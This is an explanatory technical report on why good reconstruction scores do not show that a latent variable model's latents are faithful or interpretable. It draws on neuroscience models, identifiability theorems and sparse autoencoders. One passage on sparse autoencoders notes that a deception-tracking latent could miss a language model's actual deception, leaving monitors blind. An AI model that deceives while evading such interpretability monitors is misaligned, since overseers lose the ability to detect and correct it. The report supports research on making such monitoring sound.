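# Why good reconstruction accuracy does not show that a learned model's latent representation is faithful or interpretable

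## What does reconstruction accuracy measure, and what is it taken to prove?

A latent variable model infers unmeasured variables, called latents, from a set of observations and uses them to regenerate those observations. Neuroscientists fit such models to recordings of many neurons, hoping to find the few signals that coordinate them. AI researchers fit them to the internal activity of language models, hoping to find the concepts those models use. In both fields, the usual first test of a fitted model is its reconstruction accuracy, meaning how closely its output matches the data. A high score shows that the model can reproduce the data, but models sometimes do this with latents that don't match the real signals or concepts.

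### A model of twelve neurons

Suppose that twelve neurons in some brain area fire in patterns that three hidden variables control. This is a reasonable thing to suppose. Pei, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Latents Benchmark '21*, motivate such models with the finding that neurons in large populations fluctuate together instead of acting independently, so that a few variables can summarise many cells. Versteeg, Sedler and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts enable reliable recovery*, write the real system as three equations:

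$$z_{t+1} = z_t + f(z_t), \qquad y_t = \exp g(z_t), \qquad x_t \sim \text{Poisson}(y_t)$$

Here $z_t$ is the latent state at time $t$, a vector of three numbers. The function $f$ moves the state forward in time. The function $g$ maps the three latents to twelve log firing rates, and the exponential converts those to nonnegative rates $y_t$. Electrodes record only the spike counts $x_t$, which are random with averages $y_t$.

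A fitted model has its own estimate of each part, marked with a hat. An encoder infers latents $\hat z$ from the recorded spikes. In Versteeg and colleagues' design, the encoder supplies only the starting state, and a learned rule $\hat f$ produces the rest of the sequence. A readout $\hat g$ (other papers call it the decoder, the output map or the observation model) converts the latents into predicted rates. Training adjusts all the parts together to make the recorded spikes as probable as possible under the predicted rates.

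### Scoring the output

For continuous data the simplest score is the squared error between the data $x$ and the model's output $\hat x$. Explained variance puts that error on a common scale:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat x\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\mathbb{E}[x]\|^2}$$

The fraction of variance explained is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for a model that always predicts the mean. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of the variance in the data.

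Spike counts are small whole numbers and very noisy, so neuroscientists usually score a model's predictions of them by likelihood, the probability the model gives to the observed counts. For a predicted rate $\lambda$ and a count $x$, the log probability is $x\log\lambda - \lambda - \log x!$, and the total score $\mathcal{L}$ sums this over neurons and moments. If a neuron fires twice, a model that predicted an average of 2 gave that count a probability of 0.27, while a model that predicted 0.5 gave it 0.08.

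A flexible model can score well by memorising, so researchers keep some data aside. They can hold back whole trials (repetitions of the experiment), or they can hold back neurons. The second practice is called co-smoothing, and it is the main score of the benchmark that Pei and colleagues built. During training the model has access to all the neurons. On the test trials it receives the spikes of some of them, say nine of the twelve, and must predict the firing rates of the other three. Without this split, a model that takes spikes as input could simply copy them to its output. The score comes in bits per spike:

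$$\text{bits per spike} = \frac{\mathcal{L}(\lambda; x) - \mathcal{L}(\bar\lambda; x)}{n_{\text{sp}}\log 2}$$

where $\bar\lambda$ is each held-out neuron's average rate and $n_{\text{sp}}$ is the number of spikes those neurons fired. Zero means that the model did no better than a flat average. On recordings of 182 neurons from a monkey reaching through a virtual maze, the five methods that Pei and colleagues compared scored between 0.187 and 0.346. The numbers look small, but 0.346 bits per spike means that the model raised the probability of the held-out activity by a factor of about 1.27 for every spike.

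Co-smoothing does seem to measure how well a model recovers firing rates, as intended. Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2026), in *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit*, trained 35 models on spikes from a simulated network whose true firing rates were known. Models with better co-smoothing scores also matched the true rates better, and the relation was nearly linear. However, the true rates are outputs of the readout, not the latents themselves.

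Even among scores of a model's output, one can improve while another gets worse. Pei and colleagues smoothed their best-scoring model's predicted rates over time. This lowered the co-smoothing score, but the smoothed rates predicted the speed and direction of the monkey's hand better than the original rates did.

### Faithful and interpretable

People want latents to be both faithful and interpretable, and the literature often uses one word for both. Latents are faithful if they match the variables or rules of the real system, up to some stated set of harmless changes of coordinates. (Doubling a latent and halving its weight in the readout is harmless, like converting a temperature to Fahrenheit.) They are interpretable if a person can understand them, which usually means that they are few, simple and close to familiar concepts. Versteeg and colleagues (2023) use "interpretable" for models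 that are simple and low-dimensional, and also for models that recover the system behind simulated data. That does little harm when the real system is simple. But latents can have either property without the other, and the 2026 toolkit contains an example of each case.

Versteeg and colleagues fitted LFADS, a widely used model of neural recordings, to spikes from a simulated network that remembers a stimulus by the timing of an internal oscillation relative to an outside rhythm. This is a phase code, but the inferred latents suggested the better-known rate code, in which neurons fire more for one stimulus than for another. A neuroscientist could have read the latents easily and reached the wrong theory of how the memory works. Choosing the model with the best reconstruction would have made the latents less faithful. As the number of latents in the model increased, the share of variance in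 the true firing rates that it captured rose from 0.68 to 0.77, while its State R², the share of variance in the inferred latents that a linear map from the true latents can predict, fell from 0.97 to 0.92. Even 0.92 would be considered high in most settings, which suggests that latents can be mostly right and still support a wrong theory.

In the opposite case, the same group trained a network to steer a simulated six-muscle arm towards targets while random bumps pushed the hand off course. The group has all the network's weights and activations, so they can copy it exactly, and no model could be more faithful than that copy. Yet they say its computations are not yet well understood. They found little more than a rotating pattern in its activity that resembles feedback control.

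### From matching outputs to matching latents

Researchers seldom state the reasoning that leads from a good score to a claim about the real system. Versteeg and colleagues did so in 2023, writing that anyone who uses these models to estimate hidden dynamics implicitly assumes that $\hat x \approx x$ implies $\hat z \approx z$, $\hat f \approx f$ and $\hat g \approx g$. Researchers still make this assumption. *Computation-Aware Kalman Filtering with Model Selection for Neural Dynamics* (2026), for example, describes co-smoothing as a score that "reflects the quality of the learned population-level representation".

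Pei and colleagues, who made co-smoothing the standard, wrote that it assesses only how well a model describes the observed activity. They chose it because models with very different structures can all seem correct, and they wanted a score that did not favor any one structure. They also suggested that predicting missing data might push a model of neurons towards good latents, because language models that learn to fill in missing words also form high-level representations of meaning. Training may often have this effect, but the analogy gives no way to tell whether it did for a particular model with a particular score. Pei and colleagues left measures of latent interpretability to future work.

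The squared error, the likelihood and the co-smoothing score depend only on the data $x$ and the output $\hat g(\hat z)$, so the latents affect them only through the readout. Two models that produce the same output at every moment therefore get the same scores, however much their latents differ. For example, if we add a fourth latent to the model of twelve neurons and the readout multiplies it by zero, that latent can oscillate, drift or jump without changing any score. Equal outputs guarantee equal latents only under further assumptions about the model, which is the problem of identifiability.

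A model's latents can leave out real structure or add structure that isn't there. Versteeg and colleagues illustrate both errors with a circuit that stores one bit, whose state goes up after a positive input pulse, goes down after a negative one, and otherwise stays where it is. One hypothetical model follows the upward switch but misses the downward one. This is underfitting, and it shows up in the reconstruction because the predicted firing rates are wrong after every negative pulse. A second model follows both switches but has an extra latent, so its state does not return to where it started after going up and back down. This model has a memory of past switches that the circuit lacks, an example of feature invention, and it can still reproduce the recorded activity perfectly.

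A low reconstruction score is good evidence that a model's latent representation is missing something, but a high score is little evidence about whether the representation includes structure that should not be there. A high score does not rule out omissions either, because a model can leave out real structure that barely affects the recorded neurons and lose almost no accuracy.

### Ptolemy and Copernicus

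In *Moving beyond generalization to accurate interpretation of flexible models*, a study of models of neural activity, Genkin and Engel (2020) compare the problem to one in astronomy. They write that Ptolemy's system, with the Earth at the centre, and Copernicus's, with the Sun at the centre, predicted the movements of the planets equally well.

The historical record mostly supports this. Gingerich (1975), in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, calculated the planets' actual positions in the sixteenth century and compared them with the printed tables of the time. The errors were about as large after Copernicus as before. Tables based on Ptolemy's system sometimes misplaced Mars by 5 degrees, ten times the width of the full Moon, and in 1625 the Copernican error for Mars was nearly as large. Counterbalance's *Two Mythological Arguments* attributes this to a close geometric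 equivalence between the systems. An observer on Earth records only a planet's direction, which depends on its position relative to the Earth. The Earth's yearly circle can therefore be treated as the Earth's own motion, as in Copernicus, or as an extra circle in each planet's motion, as in Ptolemy. In this analogy, the arrangement of the heavens corresponds to the latents, and a planet's direction in the sky corresponds to the output.

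"Equally well" is a little too strong. Inference's *Ptolemy versus Copernicus* examines the notebooks of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who spent decades comparing both systems with his own observations. Copernicus came closer in 116 of 148 comparisons for the longitudes (east–west positions) of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. Ptolemy came closer in 84 of 132 for the latitudes (north–south positions) of the same planets, and in 54 of 73 for the longitude of the Sun. The essay argues that Copernicus was the better predictor on balance, and that astronomers had a purely observational reason to prefer him. Even so, a sixteenth-century astronomer who cared mainly about the Sun's position would have had good reason, on accuracy alone, to keep the Earth at the centre.

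Simplicity would not have settled the choice between Ptolemy and Copernicus either. Counting only the circles needed for longitudes, Gingerich finds 18 in Copernicus and 15 in Ptolemy. Copernicus was also only partly right. He correctly had the planets going round the Sun, but on circles, and the Sun-centred system became consistently accurate only with Kepler's ellipses. Calling a model faithful therefore means little without specifying which features of the real system it is supposed to match.

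### Faithful to a brain, or to a network

It also matters which system the lat representation is supposed to describe. For a model of neural recordings, it is the circuit that produced the spikes. Researchers record a small sample of its cells, often do not know how the cells connect, and cannot look up the true latents. For a model of a language model's activity, it is the inside of another trained network, where researchers can inspect every number. The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes two fields moving in opposite directions. Neuroscientists now train large models on neural data and test them on prediction, while mechanistic interpretability researchers study how networks trained for prediction work. Success at one task does not carry over to the other. Someone could work out exactly how a network trained on brain recordings makes its predictions and still be wrong about the brain.

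The main tool for the second target has been the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It rests on the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction in the space of its activations. At any moment only a few features are active. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the standard form. The data $x$ are now the activations at one point in the network, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The encoder turns them into latents $z$, nearly all of them zero, and a linear readout adds up the matching directions $d_j$ from a large learned dictionary:

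$$\hat x = \sum_j z_j\, d_j + b$$

with $b$ a constant offset. Training minimises $\|x-\hat x\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, the squared error plus a penalty on the total size of the latents, which keeps most of them at zero. (Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and has nothing to do with firing rates.) Some versions limit the number of active latents directly. Models of neurons usually have fewer latents than there are neurons. An SAE has many more latents than its data have dimensions: for Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 latents for 2,304 activations, with between 80 and 320 active at a time.

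Users of SAEs want to know how a language model reasons, what its safety mechanisms consist of, and whether it shows signs of misalignment (pursuing ends its makers did not intend). For those purposes, a latent must correspond to something the network uses, as well as be readable. If a latent responds to text about deception but corresponds to nothing the network uses when it deceives, someone monitoring that latent could miss the deception. According to Korznikov and colleagues, the method's basic premise is that low reconstruction error and sparsity together will yield directions that line up with the network's true features. Nobody has a list of a real language model's true features to check this against.

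## When do equal outputs imply equal latents?

Equal outputs imply equal latents only under extra assumptions, because a readout can undo any invertible change to the latents. Take a model with latents $z$ and readout $g$, and choose any invertible function $h$. Now build a second model whose latents are $w = h(z)$ and whose readout applies $h^{-1}$ first and $g$ second. Its output is

$$(g\circ h^{-1})(w) = g\big(h^{-1}(h(z))\big) = g(z)$$

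which equals the first model's output at every moment. Collecting more data, or keeping some aside for testing, doesn't help to tell the two models apart, since they disagree about none of it.

Many models also assume a distribution for their latents, most often independent standard Gaussians (bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1). That restricts $h$ to functions that leave the distribution unchanged, but plenty of those remain. Suppose that $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent standard Gaussians, and rotate them by 45 degrees:

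$$w_1 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

The new latents each have variance $(1+1)/2 = 1$, and their covariance is $(1-1)/2 = 0$. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so $w_1$ and $w_2$ satisfy the model's assumption just as $z_1$ and $z_2$ did.

Let three neurons have log firing rates $2z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_1+z_2$. In the new coordinates the same log rates are $\sqrt2(w_1+w_2)$, $(w_2-w_1)/\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt2\,w_2$. When $z=(1,1)$, for instance, $w=(0,\,1.41)$, and both models predict log rates of 2, 1 and 2. No recording of these three neurons could distinguish the models, but a neuroscientist who fitted the first would report that neurons 1 and 2 each follow a single hidden variable and neuron 3 combines the two variables, while one who fitted the second would report that neuron 3 follows a single hidden variable and the other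 two neurons each combine both.

In a model with dynamics, the rules of motion change along with the coordinates. If $z_{t+1} = z_t + f(z_t)$, then

$$w_{t+1} = h\big(h^{-1}(w_t) + f(h^{-1}(w_t))\big)$$

Suppose that $z_1$ loses 10% of its value at every time step, $z_2$ loses 50%, and neither affects the other. After the same rotation, each $w$ loses 30% of its own value per step and gains 20% of the other's. The two models predict the same firing rates at every step, even though the first describes two separate processes and the second describes two that excite each other. The rotated system still has one pattern that fades by 10% per step and another that fades by 50%, because any invertible linear change of coordinates preserves decay rates and oscillation frequencies.

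### Harmless and harmful changes

It doesn't matter if a model lists the true latents in a different order, flips their signs or changes their units. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, note that there is no reasonable way to fix an order or a sign, since the horizontal position of an object could just as well run from right to left. The rotation above is different because it mixes variables, and whether mixing does harm depends on how the latents will be used.

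| Change to the latents | What survives | What it can destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering, flipping signs, rescaling | The meaning of each latent | Order, sign and units |
| Stretching each latent separately and nonlinearly | Which variable each latent stands for | Distances and straight lines |
| Any invertible linear map | Linear predictions from all the latents together, decay rates, frequencies | The meaning of single latents, and which one influences which |
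| Any smooth invertible map | The information in the latents, the number of resting points | Nearly everything else |

An engineer who predicts hand speed from all the latents by linear regression can do so equally well after an invertible linear map, because the regression weights can adjust for it. State R² also ignores such maps, and would give the rotated latents above a perfect 1. But each rotated latent shares only half its variance with each true one. If a safety team were relying on a single latent to track deception, a rotation like this would leave only half of that latent's variance tracking deception. Researchers disagree about which changes a similarity measure should ignore. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the many measures that ignore every invertible linear map with an argument by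 Kornblith and colleagues. They argue that a measure should ignore only rotations and reflections, because the relative sizes of activations matter.

### Two impossibility theorems

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews the classical result that, for linear readouts, rotations of independent latents are undetectable when the latents are Gaussian but detectable when they are not. To see why, let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, so that their values fill a square. Rotating by 45 degrees turns the square into a diamond and gives new latents $w_1$ and $w_2$. At the diamond's right-hand corner, $w_1$ is 1.41 and $w_2$ must be 0, but when $w_1=0$, $w_2$ can be anything from −1.41 to 1.41. The rotated latents therefore depend on each other, so requiring independence rules them out. Finding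 axes along which the latents are independent is called independent component analysis (ICA).

This trick fails once the readout can be an arbitrary nonlinear function. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998), and again in a 1999 journal article, that there are then infinitely many solutions, and that the differences between them are not trivial, as they are in the linear case. The proof shows how to construct independent latents from any data. Suppose that genes and diet, acting independently, determine people's heights and weights. Replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. At every height these percentiles run evenly from 0 to 100, so they are independent of height. Height and percentile together determine weight exactly, so this pair of independent latents reproduces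 the data perfectly. Starting with weight and using the percentile of height gives a different perfect pair, and neither pair is genes and diet. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this consequence absurd, since judging by independence alone, any measured variable could count as one of the hidden causes.

The same device works even when the latents are assumed to be non-Gaussian. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) shows how to convert each latent to a Gaussian through its percentiles, rotate the latents, and convert them back. With latents spread evenly between 0 and 1, the point (0.84, 0.50) becomes about (1, 0) on the Gaussian scale, then (0.71, 0.71) after a rotation of 45 degrees, and finally (0.76, 0.76). The new latents are again independent and evenly spread, and a flexible readout can compensate for the nonlinear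 change and produce the same outputs.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, turned this into a theorem about disentanglement, the goal that a change in one true factor should change only one latent. Let $z$ have at least two independent components with a density $p(z)=\prod_i p(z_i)$. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions $h$ such that $h(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, while

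$$\frac{\partial h_i(z)}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j$$

This means every new latent depends on every old one. Suppose a method finds latents that perfectly separate the factors of the real system. Another possible system, with factors $h(z)$, generates data with the same distribution, and the method's latents would completely mix up that system's factors. A method that uses only the data must give the same answer for both systems, so it is wrong about at least one.

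### Twelve thousand models

The theorem covers arbitrary systems, so it might still be possible to recover the true factors in practice. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images whose true factors (shape, position, colour and so on) were known. All the models were variational autoencoders (VAEs), which learn an encoder and a readout together while pushing the latents towards a simple assumed distribution. The group compared six methods, each with its own extra penalty meant to separate the factors, at six penalty strengths. They trained every combination from 50 random seeds, which set the network's starting weights, among other things.

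They then scored each model on six measures of disentanglement, all of which require knowing the true factors. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in these scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% was due to the random seed, which was often enough to make a run with a bad setting score higher than a run with a good one.

This would matter less if researchers could identify the runs that happened to learn disentangled latents. Locatello and colleagues tried several scores that need no labels, including the reconstruction error and the quantity that a VAE maximises in training. They found some correlations with disentanglement but no consistent pattern across data sets and measures, and concluded that choosing models this way is unlikely to work. They also tried borrowing settings from a data set with known factors. When they chose a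 setting on one seed and tested it on another, with the same data and measure, it did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9%, barely better than chance, when the measure also changed.

The true factors may still be recoverable in practice. Some of the group wrote in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) that real data may have structure the theorem ignores, and that some models may naturally converge on the right solution. In a possible example, Nelson and colleagues trained plain autoencoders (networks that only learn to reconstruct their input through a layer of latents) on four sets of images and then applied linear ICA to the latents. This raised the average score for how far each latent encodes only one true factor from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the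 best specialised method they tested. However, they used the true factors to choose among their trained models, so the result shows that good models exist but not how to recognise one without labels.

### What restores identifiability

Researchers can rule out false latents that give the same outputs either by restricting the readout, as linear ICA does, or by assuming more about the latents, which can be quite natural. In the example of the two fading processes, a researcher who knew that the true latents do not influence each other could reject the rotated version, because its latents do. Hyvärinen's *Publications* lists a 2017 method by Hyvärinen and Morioka that uses the behaviour of latents over time to rule out false latents for nonlinear readouts. The sparsity penalty of an SAE also favours some axes over others, since rotating the latents $(1, 0)$ to $(0.71, 0.71)$ raises the penalty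 by 41%.

Khemakhem and colleagues proved the best-known identifiability theorem for VAEs. They add an observed side variable $u$, such as a class label, the time, or the previous data points, and let the distribution of the latents depend on it. This breaks the rotational symmetry. In the example with two Gaussian latents, suppose the animal rests in some trials and works in others. At rest both variances are 1, and the rotation is undetectable. During work the variance of $z_1$ rises to 4. The rotated latents then each have variance 2.5, and their covariance is $(4-1)/2 = 1.5$, which gives a correlation of 0.6. A model that requires independent latents in every condition therefore cannot use them.

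The theorem needs the following assumptions.

1. **The form of the latents.** Given $u$, the latents are independent, and each has a density proportional to $Q_i(z_i)\exp\big[\sum_{j=1}^{k} T_{ij}(z_i)\,\eta_{ij}(u)\big]$. The functions $T_{ij}$ describe what can vary about a latent, and the numbers $\eta_{ij}(u)$ describe how it varies with $u$. For a Gaussian whose variance changes, $k=1$ and $T(z)=z^2$. If its mean changes too, $k=2$. The $T_{ij}$ must be differentiable almost everywhere, and no one of a latent's $T$s may be a linear combination of its others.

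2. **The noise.** The data are $x = g(z)+\varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of the latents and must not wipe out any part of the signal entirely. (Technically, its characteristic function must be nonzero almost everywhere.) Gaussian noise qualifies. If two such models then produce the same noisy data, their noise-free outputs also have the same distribution.

3. **The readout.** The function $g$ must be injective, meaning that different latent states always produce different noise-free outputs. It can otherwise be as complicated as one likes.

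4. **Enough variety.** With $n$ latents there must be $nk+1$ values of $u$ at which the parameters $\eta$ change in linearly independent ways. Three latents whose means and variances both vary need seven conditions. The assumption fails if, say, the variances of two latents always rise and fall together, because a rotation of those two would stay invisible.

The core of the proof is a subtraction. Because $g$ is injective, each noise-free output $x$ comes from a single latent state $z=g^{-1}(x)$. The log probability of $x$ in condition $u$ contains a term for how much the readout stretches space around $z$, which is exactly where an arbitrary readout could hide an arbitrary change of latents. But the readout is the same in every condition. Subtracting the log probability in condition $u_0$ from that in condition $u$ therefore removes this term and leaves

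$$\sum_{i,j} T_{ij}(z_i)\,\big[\eta_{ij}(u)-\eta_{ij}(u_0)\big] + \text{a constant}$$

Two models with equal outputs must agree on this quantity in every condition. The assumption of enough variety supplies $nk$ independent equations, which is just enough to solve for the $T_{ij}$:

$$T(z) = A\,\hat T(\hat z) + c$$

Here $\hat z$ are the fitted model's latents, $A$ is an invertible matrix and $c$ is a constant vector. Linear mixing is still possible. Under mild smoothness conditions, Khemakhem and colleagues show that each fitted latent is a function of exactly one true latent if at least two properties of each latent's distribution vary, or if only one does and its $T$ both rises and falls, as $z^2$ does. The order of the latents and a separate stretching of each remain undetermined. If the latents are Gaussian and only their means change, however, the mixing cannot be removed, because the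 means can be rotated along with everything else.

In simulations with five latents, five measured variables and 40 time segments as the side variable, their model's latents had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones. A standard VAE and two variants designed for disentanglement failed to recover them. They also compared their model with an earlier nonlinear ICA method, which trains a network to identify the segment each data point came from. On data built so that one measured variable was enough to identify the segment, the earlier method classified the segments accurately without recovering the latents. High accuracy can therefore be misleading even on a task designed to make a model recover the true latents.

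### What a researcher can check

Some of these assumptions concern things a neuroscientist can observe, such as the number of conditions in an experiment and whether the activity differs among them. It is harder to check that the latents are independent given $u$. The fitted model makes them independent by design, so finding independence there is not evidence that the true latents are independent. A good fit cannot confirm the assumption either, though a poor fit would count against it, because a single readout must work in all the conditions at once.

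Researchers can test whether the fitted readout is injective, or build injectivity into the model. But the theorem also requires the real system's readout to be injective. That assumption is false if some hidden variable in the brain has no effect on the recorded neurons, or if two brain states produce the same firing rates in them, and researchers couldn't detect either problem from the recording. The theorem also applies only to models with the same number of latents, and nobody knows the right number for a real brain area.

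The noise assumption fails for spike counts. Counts are whole numbers, and the noise in Poisson spikes grows with the firing rate instead of being independent of the latents. Khemakhem and colleagues claimed that their theorem extended to discrete data, but after publication they found an error in the proof and withdrew the claim. They now say that discrete data need a different kind of proof, though their simulations strongly suggest that the latents can be recovered from such data. The most cited guarantee for VAEs therefore does not cover spike counts, the most common data in the models of neurons that this report began with.

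When researchers cannot test the assumptions, they can at least test the conclusions against outside knowledge. Khemakhem and colleagues applied their method to brain scans of the hippocampus and compared the causal links it inferred with the known anatomy. Two of the links could not be direct connections, though both could reflect indirect effects.

### When outputs are almost equal

All these theorems start from models whose outputs have exactly the same distribution. Real models never match that well, so it matters whether almost equal outputs imply almost equal latents. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) showed that they need not, for a large family of models that includes classifiers and language models. These models are not built to reconstruct their input. They predict a label or the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the "latents" are the numbers in the last layer before the prediction.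 Writing $r(x)$ for that last-layer vector and $v_y$ for a learned vector belonging to token $y$, the predicted probability is

$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(r(x)\cdot v_y\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(r(x)\cdot v_{y'}\big)}$$

With exactly equal outputs, such models have a good guarantee. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log p(y\mid x) - \log p(y_0\mid x) = r(x)\cdot(v_y - v_{y_0})$$

so anyone who knows the probabilities of enough tokens can solve for $r(x)$, up to an invertible linear map. "Enough" means that the vectors span the whole space, which is easy for a language model: GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. Two models with identical predictions therefore have the same last layer up to a linear map. This says that the models match each other, not that either matches any true structure in the world.

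Two models can have nearly equal outputs but different latents, because the latents depend on the logarithms of the ratios between probabilities, including the ratios between tiny ones. The usual measure of difference between outputs, the KL divergence, gives tiny probabilities almost no weight. It is the average extra loss from using one model's probabilities when the other's are correct. Suppose one model gives three labels the probabilities 0.98, 0.019 and 0.001, and another model swaps the last two. The KL divergence is 0.053. If both models become more confident, with 0.9998, 0.00019 and 0.00001, it drops to 0.0005, but the log ratio of the last two labels is still +2.9 in one model and −2.9 in the other.

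Nielsen and colleagues turned this into a proof. They took one model, shuffled which token vector belonged to which label, and moved the latents to match, so that both models still gave the same label the highest probability for every input. Then they lengthened the token vectors, which makes both models more confident without moving the latents. As the length went from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map turns one set of latents into the other, stayed at or below 0.001. So two models can come as close as we like to the lowest possible loss and still have latents with no linear relation to each other.

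The group found something similar in trained networks. Two image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds had nearly the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. In one, the cluster of latents for trucks lay between those for cars and ships, and in the other between those for cars and horses. This example is less clear-cut than the theorem because the KL divergence between the two classifiers was about 1.1, so they performed equally well without making nearly equal predictions. They also had only two latents each, so the ten classes were crowded together. In the group's other experiments, wider networks learned more similar latents, so the worst cases may be rare in large models.

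### Repairs

If the KL divergence is the wrong measure, a better one should restore the guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use the logits, which are the scores $r(x)\cdot v_y$ before the model converts them to probabilities. They define $d^2$ as the average squared difference between two models' logits (shifted so that each model's logits sum to zero), and prove that

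$$\text{mean canonical correlation} \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{d^2}{m\,\mu}$$

where $m$ is the number of latents and $\mu$ is the variance of one model's logits in the weakest of the $m$ directions they use. A small difference in logits therefore guarantees similar latents, unless some of those latents barely affect the logits at all.

They also show that the KL divergence gives only a weak bound on $d$. If no probability falls below $\tau$, then $d^2$ is at most $4(\log\tau)^2/\tau$ times the KL divergence. With 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. They prove that this dependence on $\tau$ is close to the best possible, so a better proof would not tighten the bound much.

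Distillation, which trains a "student" model to copy the output of a "teacher", shows the difference. In one experiment, the teacher learned to recognise 33 classes of birds in synthetic images, along with 33 visual attributes such as crest colour. Students then learned to copy its class predictions, and the experiment tested whether a linear classifier could read the attributes from the students' latents.

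| Model | Accuracy on classes | Accuracy on attributes | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

The student trained on KL divergence was slightly better than its teacher at identifying the birds, but its latents had lost nearly all information about the attributes, for which guessing gives 0.03. The students trained on logits also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence, so some of the gap may come from better training rather than the choice of measure. Matching logits also makes a student copy the teacher's noise about unlikely labels as closely as it copies what the teacher has learned. The group has not yet tried the method on language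 models.

These results concern agreement between models, which Nelson and colleagues call statistical identifiability. They distinguish it from structural identifiability, where the latents match the real system. Their theorem on statistical identifiability extends to layers further inside a network if the rest of the network, which acts as the readout, roughly preserves distances. If the readout stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most $1+L$, then latents from two perfectly trained runs agree, up to rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most a constant times $\sqrt{2L+L^2}$. This square root falls slowly, from 0.46 at $L=0.1$ to 0.14 at $L=0.01$, so a tight bound requires a readout that preserves distances very closely.

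Several other groups have weakened the assumptions about the real system. Buchholz and Schölkopf (2025), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, proved that if the true readout nearly preserves distances locally, the latents are identifiable up to a linear map and a small error. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) gives a threshold below which departures from the assumed structure do not harm identifiability, and bounds the error for larger departures. Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, are the most optimistic. They prove that exact identifiability fails almost everywhere when a model must learn the distribution of its latents from the data. But the resulting ambiguity is small, and they argue that it is much less of an obstacle than people expect when there are many measured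 variables, as in a recording of hundreds of neurons.

None of these results lets us infer from a score of, say, 0.95 that the latents are nearly right. Nelson and colleagues' theorem on structural identifiability most closely matches the practice of fitting an autoencoder and trusting its latents. It requires independent, non-Gaussian true latents and a true readout that nearly preserves distances, which they describe as difficult to test. It also requires perfect reconstruction, so the error it allows for comes from the readout's distortion of distances, not from misfit to the data.

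## Why does training produce latent features that the real system lacks?

The identifiability theorems compare models that have the same number of latents. Nobody knows the right number for a real recording, so researchers have to guess, and if they guess too high, the model has spare latents. Training often uses them. The loss, which is the error that training reduces, depends only on the model's outputs. A change in a latent that leaves the present output the same does not raise the loss, and it lowers the loss if it helps the model compute later outputs. Versteeg and colleagues (2023) suggested that this is why models of neural recordings learn needlessly complicated latents. A model can learn such latents even when the real system has only one variable and no noise.

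### One real variable, two latents

Suppose a system has a single latent $z$, which starts at 1 and keeps 80% of its value at each step, and we measure $y = z + z^2$.

| Step | $z$ | $z^2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.4096 | 1.0496 |

We fit a model whose dynamics and readout are both linear. With one latent, its output shrinks by the same fraction at every step. The real output shrinks by 28% in the first step, but the rate then falls gradually, to about 22% in the tenth, so a one-latent model that gets the first two values right is 37% too low after ten steps. (A constant offset in the readout would help, but the fit would still not be exact.) With two latents, the model can fit perfectly:

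$$w_1' = 0.8\,w_1, \qquad w_2' = 0.64\,w_2, \qquad y = w_1 + w_2$$

The prime marks the value at the next step, and both latents start at 1. The first latent equals $z$, and the second equals $z^2$, which keeps $0.8^2 = 0.64$ of its value at each step.

The model also fits trials it has never seen. If $z$ starts at 0.5, the encoder only has to set the latents to $(0.5,\,0.25)$, and every later output is right. Testing on held-out trials therefore doesn't reveal the extra latent. A researcher who assumed that each latent matched a real process would report two separate processes, one fading by 20% per step and the other by 36%, in a system that has only one.

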